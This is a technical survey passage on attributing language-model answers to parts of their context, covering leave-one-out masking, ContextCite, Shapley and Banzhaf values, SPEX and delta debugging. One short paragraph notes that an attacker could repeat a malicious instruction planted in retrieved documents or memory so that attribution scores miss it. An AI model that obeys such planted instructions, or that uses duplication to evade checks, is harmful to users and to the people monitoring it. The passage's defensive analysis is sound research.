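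In the main sample from MMLongBench-Doc, a benchmark of long PDFs, 19.5% of questions had a strict copy outside the gold locations (95% interval 14.0% to 26.4%). Correcting for the copies that Claude missed raises the estimate to 30% to 33%, though the correction relies on very few questions. Repetition varied widely by document type. Across the main sample and an earlier one, 14 of 26 questions about financial reports had copies, compared with 1 of 24 about tutorials and workshops.

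To test how copies affect removal tests, the researchers selected 59 facts with copies and 98 without. Most tests gave the model six pages. If the fact had a copy on another page, the six included a page with a copy. The researchers covered text with grey boxes, or replaced it with "[masked]" for a model that reads only text. They masked either the gold locations alone or every known location of the fact. The table covers questions with copies that each model answered correctly when nothing was masked.

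| Model | Answers | Still correct with gold masked | Still correct with all masked | Correct with gold masked but wrong with all masked (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29 | 86% | 31% | 55% (37–75%) |
| InternVL3-8B | 26 | 77% | 31% | 46% (27–67%) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 | 94% | 53% | 41% (23–59%) |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 25 | 76% | 20% | 56% (38–76%) |

For 41% to 56% of these answers, masking only the gold location would have made that location look unnecessary, even though the answer depended on the fact stated there. Masking random lines with the same total area changed only 4% to 10% of answers, so the amount of hidden text does not explain the result.

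Two of the models failed a check set in advance. When a fact had no copies, no more than 20% of answers were supposed to survive masking, excluding questions the model could answer without the document. For InternVL3, 20.4% survived, and for GPT-6.1 Sol, 28.4%. In most of the surviving cases, the fact was still somewhere in the input, for example in a picture. Such answers survive both kinds of masking, so they make the measured effect of copies too small. The larger limitation is that the test used few questions, selected to include copies, so the percentages do not apply to documents in general.

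Copies also affect which questions a benchmark includes. DocAttriBench covers each element of a page in turn and keeps the element whose removal makes the correct answer least likely. It filters out ambiguous cases, which can include repeated information. Among 145 questions that Yuan and colleagues could compare, DocAttriBench kept 78 of the 115 without a copy (68%) and 11 of the 30 with one (37%). They did not have the filter's records, so they cannot be certain the filter caused the gap, but the gap appeared for every type of evidence. A test that used only the remaining questions would include fewer of the cases where removing one element at a time fails.

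Some systems use masking to decide whether to give an answer. EVICT covers the region a model cites and withholds the answer if covering it makes no difference. If Qwen2.5-VL had always cited the gold location, this rule would have withheld 86% of its correct answers to questions with copies, compared with 16% for questions without copies.

Repetition also makes it harder to identify the source of a claim. *Cited but Unused* (2026) reports that leave-one-out scored between 0.54 and 0.67 at identifying the source across six models, where 0.5 is chance. When several sources state the same thing, deleting one has little effect, whichever source the model used. Removing all of them together can show that the answer depends on the fact, but not which copy the model used.

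### What RISE measures

Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, argue that repeated text should receive low scores. Their method, RISE (short for Redundancy-Insensitive Scoring of Explanation), scores each part by what it adds to the rest of the context:

$$\text{RISE}(s_i) = \frac{I(s_i; T \mid C \setminus \{s_i\})}{\sum_j I(s_j; T \mid C \setminus \{s_j\})}$$

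Here *T* is the model's output, usually its next token. The numerator is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much a part helps on average to predict the output when all the other parts are already known. The denominator makes the scores add up to 1.

Sengupta and colleagues give the example of someone who asks the way to a café and gets the same directions from two people and different ones from a third. They argue that a good explanation would mainly credit the first person and give the second almost nothing. But their formula treats identical statements the same, so it gives both a score of zero, as they prove. They also claim to prove that adding redundant text leaves the scores of the original parts unchanged. Exact copies contradict this, because adding a copy of a sentence with a positive score reduces that score to zero.

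The researchers tested RISE with GPT-2 on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. They duplicated, paraphrased or reordered parts of the prompt and compared the scores only when the model's output stayed the same. On their measure of how much credit is split between copies, where lower is better, RISE scored 0.50 and a perturbation method scored 0.73. Attention weights, which measure how strongly the model connects each token to the others, had the best score, 0.29.

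A second test used prompts with overlapping retrieved passages. RISE and leave-one-out produced the same averages, including a score of 0.0139 for splitting credit between overlapping passages, compared with 0.84 for attention. The match between RISE and leave-one-out makes sense because both methods measure what a part adds when all the others are present. The test gives no reason to use RISE instead of leave-one-out for retrieved documents.

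Sengupta and colleagues also object that perturbation gives too much credit to "structurally dominant" parts such as the question. In one example, perturbation gave 0.92 of the credit to the question and 0.08 to one passage. RISE-Lite, a simpler version of their method, gave the question almost none and divided the credit among the system instruction and three passages. They argue that removing the question disrupts the response whatever the evidence is, so its high score is little help in identifying which evidence the model used.

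They are right about that, but a score near zero is hard to justify under their own definition. A passage can answer many questions, so the model usually cannot recover the question from the passages. Keeping the question fixed and removing only the evidence avoids the problem without a new scoring method.

### Whether copies deserve low scores

Giving each copy a low score is correct if importance means what would change if that copy disappeared, but misleading if it means whether the answer depends on the fact. RISE, like leave-one-out, measures the effect of losing an individual copy, so its low scores do not correct leave-one-out's treatment of duplicates. Testing whether the answer depends on the fact requires removing every copy.

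The choice matters most when the repeated text is harmful. Sengupta and colleagues hope that RISE will help expose malicious instructions hidden in retrieved documents or a system's memory. But an attacker who included the same instruction twice could make both copies score zero. Someone checking the context would need to score the copies as a group.

The model itself can also gain less from repeated documents than from varied ones. In *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026) tested models on 1,900 questions about invented events, whose answers the models could not have learned in training. Llama-3.1-8B answered 72.6% correctly with one document, 72.1% with five exact copies, and 71.6% with five paraphrases. With five documents of different kinds, such as a news report and a blog post, it answered 87.8% correctly. Three other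 models showed the same broad pattern, although the smallest gained slightly from some repetition.

Ross and colleagues conclude that variety itself helps. Another explanation is that some kinds of document are easier to use. Llama-3.1-8B answered 84.6% of questions correctly when given a single encyclopaedia entry and 61.9% when given a single social media document. Every set of five included an encyclopaedia entry. Either way, documents that support the same answer are not always interchangeable, so a tester who groups them should also test them separately.

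These experiments did not include conflicting evidence. Ross and colleagues cite other work in which repeating a claim swayed models when sources disagreed or the subject was controversial. Suppose one document gives the right date for an event and three copies of another give the wrong date. If the model follows the majority, removing one copy still leaves two against one, so the answer stays wrong and each copy scores zero, even though the number of copies caused the mistake.

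To separate the effect of repetition from the effect of the claim itself, the tester can run the model with all the copies, with one copy and with none. If the output changes when the copies are reduced to one, repetition mattered. If it changes when the last copy is removed, the claim mattered even when stated once.

### Grouping copies and testing pairs

The simplest remedy is to group near-duplicates and remove each group together. *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a similar way to preserve citations when shortening retrieved text, which is to merge near-duplicate sentences and cite every member of the group. Grouping by similar wording alone is risky, however, because sentences that look alike can state different facts, as in "The museum opens at nine on weekdays" and "The museum opens at ten on Sundays."

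Yuan and colleagues tested a more careful procedure. A model that reads both text and images writes down the fact in the gold location and lists its key words and numbers. The procedure searches the document for passages that contain these terms or resemble the fact, and the same model checks whether each passage establishes the fact by itself. The procedure then masks the gold location and all the accepted passages at the same time.

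With this procedure, the share of answers that survived fell from 76–86% to 32–38% across the three models compared. Masking every known location in equally large blocks lowered it to 20–24%. Masking an equal extra area of unrelated text changed it by less than five percentage points. The procedure still missed about half of the pages with copies, so a surviving answer may depend on a copy it missed.

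Masking every block that contained one of the key words or numbers removed more of the evidence, and only 8% to 21% of answers survived. But this rule hid three times as much text, and only 27% of the extra blocks contained a real copy, compared with 61% for the procedure that checks each passage. It also made the answer wrong for 9.5% of the correctly answered questions without copies, compared with 3.3% for the checking procedure.

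Neither method would reliably find the redundancy in the footbridge example, because C contains "2014" while A and B do not, and neither of them establishes the date by itself. The tester can find this kind of redundancy by testing pairs of parts, but 20 parts form 190 pairs and 100 parts form 4,950.

The tester can use fewer runs by first giving the model each part alone. If C is sufficient but removing it from the full context changes nothing, other evidence must be able to replace it. The tester can then leave C out and repeat the leave-one-out test on the rest. A and B now each score 1, which identifies them as the replacement. This takes roughly two runs per part, but it works only when at least one part is sufficient alone. Otherwise, the tester can start with pairs that concern the same person, event or number.

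### When testing groups first discards the evidence

AttriBoT tests sentences only in the highest-scoring paragraphs, a shortcut that can fail when two paragraphs state the same fact. Suppose someone asks how many people visited a zoo in 2023, and the model gives the right total with a probability of 0.90.

| Paragraph removed | Probability of the right total | Score |
|---|---|---|
| summary, which states the total | 0.88 | 0.02 |
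| how the zoo counts visitors | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| new enclosures | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| ticket sales, which states the total again | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| visitors in earlier years | 0.85 | 0.06 |

If the tester keeps only the two highest-scoring paragraphs, it keeps the ones on how the zoo counts visitors and on the figures for earlier years, and discards both paragraphs that state the total. Removing the discarded paragraphs together might lower the probability to 0.05, a score of 2.89. MExGen would not search inside either of them, because it divides only high-scoring paragraphs.

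The tester can catch this mistake by running the model once more with only the selected paragraphs. If the model no longer gives the right total, the search has discarded something the answer depends on. The tester can then return to the full context and remove the discarded paragraphs in pairs.

If a paragraph states the evidence twice, deleting the whole paragraph removes both copies and gives a high score, but deleting any one sentence may give a score of zero. A high-scoring paragraph with no high-scoring sentence therefore probably states the evidence more than once, and the tester should then remove pairs of sentences within it.

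## Estimating influence from many random removals

Leave-one-out gives every sentence about the footbridge a score of zero, but a tester can avoid this by removing random groups of sentences. If the tester flips a coin for each sentence to decide whether to keep it, some prompts will contain C without A or B, others will contain A and B without C, and a few will contain none of the three. The model's answers will differ across these prompts, so the tester can estimate a sentence's influence by comparing the answers to prompts that contain it with the answers to prompts that don't.

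Random removal also makes better use of each run when answers vary by chance. With 30 parts and 620 runs, leave-one-out compares 20 runs without a given part to 20 runs of the full context. If the tester instead removes a random half of the parts in each run, every run provides evidence about every part, and the tester can compare about 310 runs that include a given part to about 310 that don't. However, this measures a part's average effect when about half of the other text is missing, which may differ from its effect in the full prompt.

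### How ContextCite works

ContextCite, the method that Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced, uses random removals to build a surrogate model, a simple formula that predicts how the language model will respond when parts are missing. The steps are:

1. Generate a response from the full context, and choose either the whole response or one statement in it to explain.
2. Keep each part of the context with a probability of one half, and delete the rest.
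3. Compute the probability *p* of the original response given the remaining text.
4. Convert *p* to log-odds, which are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)).
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with new random selections, at least 32 times in the published tests.
6. Fit a sparse linear model that predicts the log-odds from the parts present.
7. Use the model's weights as the parts' scores.

The method converts probabilities to log-odds because a probability must stay between 0 and 1, while a sum of weights, like log-odds, can be any number. A probability of 0.5 becomes 0, 0.9 becomes 2.2 and 0.99 becomes 4.6. For a long response, *p* is so small that 1 − *p* is almost 1, so the log-odds are almost equal to the log-probability.

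The linear model predicts

$$\hat{y}(x) = b + \sum_j w_j x_j$$

where *xⱼ* is 1 if part *j* is present and 0 if it isn't, *wⱼ* is the part's weight, and *b* is the prediction for an empty context. A weight of 2.3 means that adding the part multiplies the predicted odds of the response by about ten. ContextCite chooses the weights with a method called LASSO, which minimises

$$\frac{1}{2m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(y_i - \hat{y}(x^{(i)})\right)^2 + \lambda \sum_j |w_j|$$

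over the *m* runs. The first term measures the prediction error. The second is a penalty on large weights, which sets many of the small ones to exactly zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues set λ to 0.01.

In one ContextCite example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a context of 98 sentences. ContextCite needed 32 removals, while leave-one-out would have needed 98. Two sentences accounted for most of the response. The log-odds of the response fell into four clusters, depending on which of the two sentences were present. A linear model suits this case well because the effect of removing both sentences was roughly the sum of the effects of removing each one alone.

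### Why 32 runs can be enough

With 98 weights and 32 results, infinitely many sets of weights fit the results perfectly, so ordinary regression gives no basis for choosing between them. LASSO favours sets with few non-zero weights, which suits a response that depends on only a few sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite a theorem that the number of runs then needs to grow only in proportion to *k* log *d*, where *d* is the number of parts and *k* is the number that matter. If *k* stays the same, going from 98 sentences to 872, the length of the longest article in their tests, raises the number of runs needed by about 48%. Doubling the number of relevant sentences doubles the number of runs needed.

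They checked how many sentences usually matter by deleting each one separately and counting those whose removal changed a statement's probability at least twofold. The number was often small, both for summaries of news articles and for answers from Wikipedia pages. But this check is a leave-one-out test, so it misses repeated facts and may undercount the sentences that matter.

Repetition causes problems for the linear model too, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect. If five sentences state the same fact, a random selection omits all five only once in 32 runs on average, and there is a 36% chance that this never happens in 32 runs. The tester would then never see how the language model answers without the fact. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest holding out a few runs and checking whether the linear model predicts them, but such a small check would probably miss the same rare case.

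### Tests on three datasets

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite with Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. For TyDi QA, the models answered questions about whole Wikipedia articles, which averaged 166 sentences. HotpotQA contexts averaged 42 sentences. For CNN/DailyMail, the models summarised news articles, which averaged 32 sentences.

The researchers measured how far a statement's log-probability fell when they removed the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences, and how well the scores predicted the effects of other random removals. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, a measure of similarity in meaning, and two methods that use the model's attention or gradients. The attention-based method came close with Llama-3-8B but did poorly with Phi-3-mini. Using up to 256 runs sometimes improved the scores further.

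No method can beat leave-one-out at finding the single sentence whose removal hurts the answer most, because leave-one-out tries them all. ContextCite does better when several sentences are removed, and it needs fewer runs when the text is long. Its 32 runs are about a fifth of what leave-one-out needs for an average TyDi QA article, but no fewer than it needs for an average news article. Both models tested are small and date from 2024, so the results may not hold for models that reason at length before they answer.

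### Shapley and Banzhaf values

A linear surrogate estimates an average effect. Game theorists defined two such averages long before language models existed, to divide credit among the members of a coalition. Both look at a part's marginal effect, *v*(*S* ∪ {*s*}) − *v*(*S*), which is the change when part *s* joins a set *S* of other parts. The Shapley value averages this over all the orders in which the tester could add the parts:

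$$\phi_s = \sum_{S \subseteq U \setminus \{s\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\left[v(S \cup \{s\}) - v(S)\right]$$

The Banzhaf value gives every set of other parts equal weight:

$$\beta_s = \frac{1}{2^{\,n-1}} \sum_{S \subseteq U \setminus \{s\}} \left[v(S \cup \{s\}) - v(S)\right]$$

For the footbridge, D never changes the answer, so both of its values are zero and we can leave it out. That leaves six orders for the other three sentences:

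| Order of adding | Sentence that makes the answer right |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | B |
| A, C, B | C |
| B, A, C | A |
| B, C, A | C |
| C, A, B | C |
| C, B, A | C |

C makes the difference in four of the six orders, so its Shapley value is 2/3. A and B get 1/6 each. C's Banzhaf value is 3/4, because adding C changes the answer unless A and B are both already present, which is one case in four. A and B each have a Banzhaf value of 1/4, because adding either one changes the answer only when the other is present and C is absent.

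The Shapley values add up to 1, which is the difference between the full context and the empty one. The Banzhaf values add up to 1.25.

### What a linear fit predicts

Suppose the tester runs all the subsets and fits a linear model without a penalty. The weights are then the Banzhaf values. *Kernel Banzhaf* (2024) proves this for any value function and credits Hammer and Holzman with a 1992 proof for cases like the footbridge, where the value is always 0 or 1 and adding parts never lowers it. The footbridge model predicts *v* directly, because the log-odds of 0 and 1 are infinite. Its constant *b* is zero. A formula that adds up Shapley values instead makes different mistakes:

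| Sentences kept | True value | Sum of Banzhaf values | Sum of Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| B | 0 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| C | 1 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| A, B | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| A, C | 1 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| B, C | 1 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| A, B, C | 1 | 1.25 | 1.00 |

The linear fit predicts 1.25 for the full context, although the true value is 1. It has the lowest squared error of any linear formula over all the subsets, and it accounts for 73% of the variation. The Shapley values give the correct value for the full context but are further off than the linear fit for {A, B}, predicting 0.33 even though that set is sufficient.

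ContextCite's penalty changes the weights again. With all the subsets and a λ of 0.01, C's weight falls from 0.75 to 0.71, and the weights of A and B each fall from 0.25 to 0.21. If λ is above 0.0625, their weights drop to zero, and the explanation no longer includes the second way of reaching the answer.

A linear fit can also produce Shapley values if the tester weights the runs differently. Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee proposed in 2017, gives the most weight to runs that keep almost everything or almost nothing. With ten parts, a run that keeps one part counts 70 times as much as a run that keeps five. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that their own equal weighting identified more influential sentences than this weighting did, especially with few runs.

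### What the averages hide

Suppose one context contains two copies of the same fact, and the model needs only one of them. In another context, the model needs two different facts together.

| Context | Leave-one-out score of each part | Shapley value of each | Banzhaf value of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| two copies, either is enough | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| two facts, the model needs both | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

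Someone who sees only the averages cannot tell these cases apart, although the model needs only one of the two parts in one case and both in the other. With five parts, each has a Shapley value of 1/5 and a Banzhaf value of 1/16, whether the parts are copies or the model needs all of them.

Averages also divide credit among copies. If the tester pastes in C a second time, each copy's Shapley value is 5/12, down from 2/3 for the single sentence. The first copy is still sufficient alone, but the tester can't tell that from its value of 5/12. Nor can the tester tell from A's value of 1/6 that A works only with B. To find out which sets are necessary or sufficient, the tester has to look at the results for the sets themselves.

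### A comparison on retrieved documents

Nematov, Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Source Attribution in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compared these methods on 100 questions from Natural Questions, a set of Google searches, and 100 from BioASQ, a biomedical set. Each question came with ten documents, of which five could help with the answer, four were on the same topic but didn't help, and one was irrelevant. Ten documents have 1,024 subsets, which is few enough to compute exact Shapley values.

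The researchers measured the log-probability of the original response. For each question, they found the group of *k* documents whose joint removal lowered it most, then checked how many of each method's top *k* documents belonged to that group. These are the results for three documents on Natural Questions, where a random choice would score 0.30:

| Method | Runs | Qwen 3B | Mistral 7B | Llama 8B |
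|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 11 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| ContextCite | 32 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Kernel SHAP | 32 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| ContextCite | 100 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Kernel SHAP | 100 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Random orders (TMC-Shapley) | 100 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Exact Shapley | 1,024 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.78 |

ContextCite with 100 runs did about as well as exact Shapley values, which used ten times as many runs. Leave-one-out was clearly worse here, but the gap was smaller on BioASQ, where it scored 0.69 to 0.71 and exact Shapley values scored 0.79 to 0.80. TMC-Shapley estimates Shapley values by adding the documents one at a time in random orders. Each order takes about ten runs, so 100 runs cover only about ten orders, which is too few for a good average.

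Even exact Shapley values missed about a quarter of the documents, because a ranking of individual documents cannot fully describe the effects of groups. With so few documents, a tester can do better by testing the groups directly, since ten documents form only 45 pairs and 120 groups of three.

The Shapley value's additivity guarantee is about adding two value functions together. If a tester scores each subset of retrieved documents for accuracy and for style, a document's Shapley value for the total score is the sum of its Shapley values for the two separate scores, however much the documents interact. Nematov and colleagues misread this guarantee when they argue that the Shapley value's guarantees generally fail for retrieved documents because the documents' effects don't add up.

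They also wrote 20 test cases for each of three relationships between documents, using fictional facts that the models could not have learned in training.

- **Redundancy.** Two documents described the same greeting in a fictional country. Whichever came first got the higher score. Nematov and colleagues call this position bias, but the wording may explain it. When the first document mentioned "touching elbows", so did Mistral's response, and when the other document came first, the response copied its phrase "elbow-touch greeting". The outcome measure was the probability of those exact words, so the document that contained them naturally scored higher.
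- **Complementarity.** Each of two documents contained half of the answer. All the methods identified both documents.
- **Synergy.** One document named the most popular actor on a planet, and the other gave her salary. Asked for the salary of the most popular actor, the model supposedly needed both, but every method gave most of the credit to the document with the salary, in either order. The same pattern appeared across the synergy cases for all three models.

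Nematov and colleagues conclude that the methods undervalue the document that names the actor. But the salary document also names her, and a model that sees only this document could reasonably guess that she is the actor in question. If so, the unequal scores are right, and the test case doesn't require both documents, though it was meant to. Comparing the answers the model gives when it sees each document alone would show whether it needs both.

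They also note that scores alone are not enough to distinguish duplicates from complementary documents, as in the example of the two facts above. Comparing the results for different subsets makes it possible to tell them apart.

### Models that include interactions

A surrogate can also have terms for groups of parts, but the number of possible groups is large. For example, 100 parts form 161,700 groups of three. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) searches for the important groups without testing each one.

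SPEX uses a Fourier transform, which rewrites the value function as a sum with one term for every set of parts. For the footbridge, let *a* be −1 if sentence A is present and +1 if it isn't, and define *b* and *c* in the same way. The sum is then

$$v = \tfrac{1}{8}\left(5 - a - b - 3c + ab - ac - bc + abc\right)$$

This formula gives the right value for every subset. Multiplying a pair's coefficient by 4 gives the average interaction between its two sentences. For A and B this is +1/2, because their interaction is +1 when C is absent and 0 when C is present. For A and C it is −1/2. The formula therefore contains both the synergy between A and B and their redundancy with C. A model with terms for single sentences and pairs, but without the last term, accounts for 93% of the variation, compared with 73% for the linear model.

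With 100 parts, the sum has 2¹⁰⁰ terms. SPEX assumes that only a few coefficients are large and that each of these involves few parts, usually no more than five. It plans the removals so that the terms fall into 256 groups, and the runs give the total of the coefficients in each group. If a group contains only one large coefficient, the total is close to that coefficient.

SPEX then works out which set of parts the coefficient belongs to. It repeats the runs with certain parts switched, so that each run removes the switched parts it kept before and keeps those it removed. The coefficient's sign flips if its set contains an odd number of the switched parts. After several such changes, the pattern of signs identifies the set. SPEX chooses the parts to switch with an error-correcting code, like those used to send data over noisy channels, so it can still identify the set when some signs are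 wrong. It subtracts the terms it has found, which may leave a single large term in other groups, and continues. It uses three different groupings to separate terms that share a group.

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews and two sets of questions, using a small classifier and Llama-3.2-3B. SPEX predicted the models' responses to random removals up to 20% better than methods that score parts separately. In one HotpotQA example with 128 sentences, the strongest three-sentence interaction was among the sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer.

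Kang and colleagues also used SPEX on GPT-4o mini. They could do this with a closed model because the test needed only the score of a single word, "true". They gave the model a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track, and it wrongly rejected the statement "You should not pull the lever" 92.1% of the time. SPEX found that the two mentions of "trolley", together with "pulling" and "lever", pushed the model towards the wrong answer. Kang and colleagues suggest that the model had learned the familiar puzzle too well.

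SPEX needs about 20,000 runs for 100 parts. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced this roughly tenfold by also assuming that a strong interaction usually comes with strong effects for smaller groups of the same parts. It removes random selections of parts, then trains decision trees to predict the results, with each new tree correcting the errors left by the earlier ones. A tree that splits first on C, then A, then B can reproduce the footbridge table exactly. ProxySPEX then converts the trees into Fourier terms and keeps the largest. About 200 terms were enough in two of the tests.

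Butler and colleagues found that more than 80% of the next-smaller groups were also among the strongest terms. This evidence came from a film review classifier and a model that matches images with captions, not from a model that writes answers. The assumption can also fail. Suppose a prompt contains two notices with conflicting opening times, and the model gives a time only when it sees exactly one of them. Each notice helps when the other is absent and hurts when the other is present, so its average effect is zero even though the two interact strongly. In simulations with interactions of this kind, the decision trees did badly.

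ProxySPEX predicted the effects of removals about 15% to 25% better than LASSO on average, in tests that included Llama models answering questions from HotpotQA and DROP, another reading-comprehension set. As the researchers added runs, ProxySPEX kept improving after LASSO had stopped. But even their smallest budget comes to about 1,300 runs for 100 parts, and their largest to about 5,300.

### When the answers vary

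Shapley values add up to the difference between the full and empty contexts (efficiency), parts with identical effects get identical values (symmetry), and a part that never changes anything gets zero (the null-player property). These properties hold if every subset has one fixed value. In *llmSHAP*, Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) examined what happens when a model can give different answers to the same prompt.

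With two parts, the Shapley values are

$$\phi_A = \tfrac12[v(A) - v(\varnothing)] + \tfrac12[v(A,B) - v(B)]$$
$$\phi_B = \tfrac12[v(B) - v(\varnothing)] + \tfrac12[v(A,B) - v(A)]$$

When we add them, the *v*(*A*) terms cancel, and so do the *v*(*B*) terms. But if the tester runs the model again for each term, the model may answer correctly from A the first time and wrongly the second. The two values of *v*(*A*) then don't cancel, and the sum is off by 1/2.

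Naudot and colleagues solve this by running each subset once and reusing the result. This restores efficiency, meaning that the values add up again, and with ten parts it reduces the number of runs from 10,240 to 1,024. But if the model happens to answer wrongly in the only run on a subset, the calculation treats that subset as always failing. A sensible compromise is to run each subset several times and use the average throughout. The values still add up for those averages, and chance affects them less.

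They report that symmetry and the null-player property hold without this fix, but their proofs apply only if the measured results happen to be equal. In practice, an irrelevant part will usually get a score slightly above or below zero, and two identical parts will get different scores by chance.

To reduce the number of runs, Naudot and colleagues also tried computing Shapley values within a sliding window of a few neighbouring parts. They keep everything outside the window and average the results as the window moves. For ten parts and a window of three, this takes at most 64 runs. But parts that can replace each other may never share a window. With a window of two, the footbridge sentences A, B, C and D score 0, 1/4, 1/4 and 0. A and B have identical roles but different scores, because only B is next to C.

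In a test with GPT-4.1 mini, which suggested diagnoses from lists of four to ten symptoms, reusing results stayed closest to the full calculation. The sliding window was less stable, and leave-one-out fluctuated most. The full calculation also varied by chance, so it was an imperfect standard.

### Choosing a method

The number of parts rules out some methods immediately. With up to about ten parts, the tester can run every subset, which takes 32 runs for five parts and 1,024 for ten. Those results provide every score in this section, all the interactions, and the necessary and sufficient sets. For 100 parts, the options are quite different:

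| Method | Runs for 100 parts, before repeats | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 101 | little overlap, and the question is about the full prompt |
| Linear surrogate | 32 to 256 | a few parts probably matter, mostly independently |
| Shapley values from 100 random orders | about 10,000 | the scores must add up to the total effect |
| ProxySPEX | about 1,300 to 5,300 | parts probably repeat or depend on each other |

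Shapley sampling is hard to justify for most investigations. It takes far more computation than a linear surrogate and still doesn't distinguish copies of a fact from facts that work only together. *TextGenSHAP* (Enouen, Nakhost and colleagues, 2024) reports a faster method for open models, which explains whole documents within seconds and individual tokens in minutes instead of hours. Users of closed models may have to pay for every run. If Shapley values are necessary, Kernel SHAP is a better choice than sampling random orders.

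A tester who can see only the text of new replies can fit a linear surrogate or ProxySPEX to whether the answer stayed the same. Each run then provides less information, so the estimates need more runs.

If the budget is a few hundred runs and the context may repeat information, a linear surrogate can shortlist the top five parts of the context. The tester then runs the model on all 32 subsets of those parts twice, once with the rest of the context and once without it. Suppose the model gives the right answer from two of the five parts alone, but also gives it from the rest of the context with all five removed. Either the rest of the context contains more evidence for the answer, or the model can give the answer without any context. The run with no context helps to tell which.

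## Finding a smallest set of parts that preserves the answer

Running the model on every subset is practical for a shortlist of five parts, but a long context has too many subsets, so the tester has to search only some of them. A simple method is to rank the parts by score and keep the top one, then the top two, and so on until the model gives its original answer again. The resulting set is sufficient but often larger than necessary.

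Suppose the context for the footbridge question has two sentences saying that the bridge closed in 2011 and three saying that it reopened three years after closing, but none giving the year it reopened. The model needs one sentence of each kind to answer. The two sentences about the closure have a Banzhaf value of 0.44 each, and the three about the reopening have 0.19 each. The top two sentences therefore state the same fact, and the model can't answer from them alone, so a tester who keeps sentences in order of value has to keep three, although two would be enough.

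Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, studied a neural network that rated the aroma of beers from written reviews. They ranked the words with several methods, including LIME and masking one word at a time. When they kept only as many top-ranked words as their own search needed to reach the threshold for a positive rating, the network's score often fell well short of that threshold. When they kept adding words until the score reached it, the sets became much larger.

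### Removing parts one by one

Backward elimination starts from the full context. The tester deletes one part and runs the model. If the answer stays the same, the part stays out, and otherwise it goes back in. The tester then moves on to the next part. For the footbridge, the result depends on the order:

| Step | Order A, B, C, D | Order C, A, B, D |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | B, C, D give "2014", so A stays out | A, B, D give "2014", so C stays out |
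| 2 | C, D give "2014", so B stays out | B, D give "cannot tell", so A goes back |
| 3 | D gives "cannot tell", so C goes back | A, D give "cannot tell", so B goes back |
| 4 | C gives "2014", so D stays out | A, B give "2014", so D stays out |
| Result | {C} | {A, B} |

Both results are minimal, but only {C} is the smallest. A tester who tried only the first order would not learn that A and B can replace C. For the same reason, deleting the passage a search found may not fix a wrong answer.

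One pass takes *n* runs for *n* parts. The result is certain to be minimal if the model is monotone, meaning that adding parts never destroys the answer. The tester kept each part because the answer disappeared without it, even though the context still contained every other part of the final set. If the model is monotone, removing that part from the final set would also make the answer disappear.

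A slower version tries removing each remaining part on its own at every step, then deletes the one that matters least. This takes *n*(*n* + 1)/2 runs, or 210 for 20 parts. It works best with a graded measure such as log-probability. If the tester can see only whether the answer stayed the same, many parts will tie, and the choice between them will be arbitrary.

### Adding parts to an empty context

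Forward addition works in the opposite direction. The tester gives the model each part alone, keeps the one that helps most, and then tries adding each of the others to it. The search stops when the answer appears. In the footbridge example, this finds {C} in the first round. Because the prompts stay short, each run takes less compute when the context is long.

This method can keep unnecessary sentences when pieces of evidence help only in combination. If the context contains only A, B and D, no sentence helps alone, so the tester may start with D. Adding A and then B restores the answer, but the set still includes D, which is unnecessary. Forward addition should therefore end with a pass of backward elimination. Carter and colleagues prefer elimination from the start because it tests each part while the parts it depends on are still present.

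### Delta debugging

Removing one part at a time is slow if the input has thousands of parts. Zeller and Hildebrandt (2002), in *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, faced this problem with software faults. Given a long input that crashed a program, they wanted the shortest piece that still crashed it. Their algorithm, delta debugging, tries to discard large groups first. Applied to a language model, it works like this:

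1. Divide the parts into two halves and run the model on each half alone.
2. If one half preserves the answer, discard the other half and start again.
3. If neither does, divide the parts into twice as many groups. Run the model on each group alone, then on everything except that group.
4. If a group preserves the answer alone, keep only that group and return to step 1. If the answer survives without a group, discard that group and continue with the others.
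5. If nothing can go, make the groups smaller. Stop when each group is a single part and removing any of them loses the answer.

If only the seventh of eight parts matters, delta debugging takes five runs. Parts 1 to 4 don't preserve the answer, 5 to 8 do, 5 and 6 don't, 7 and 8 do, and 7 alone does. In Zeller and Hildebrandt's worked example, where parts 1, 7 and 8 are all needed, it takes 19 runs, while one pass of backward elimination would take eight.

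Their tests on real software show the same contrast. They reduced an 896-line web page that crashed the Mozilla browser to a single line in 57 runs. But they needed more than 700 runs to reduce a 755-character program that crashed a compiler to 77 characters, almost as many as testing each character once. Delta debugging is therefore worth using on long contexts where the evidence is probably in one place. For a context of 20 sentences, a single elimination pass is simpler.

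| Search | Runs for 100 parts | What the tester gets |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination, one pass | 100 | a minimal set, if the model is monotone |
| Elimination, least important part first | 5,050 | a set that cannot lose any single part |
| Addition, most helpful part first | 199 for a set of two | a sufficient set, perhaps with spare parts |
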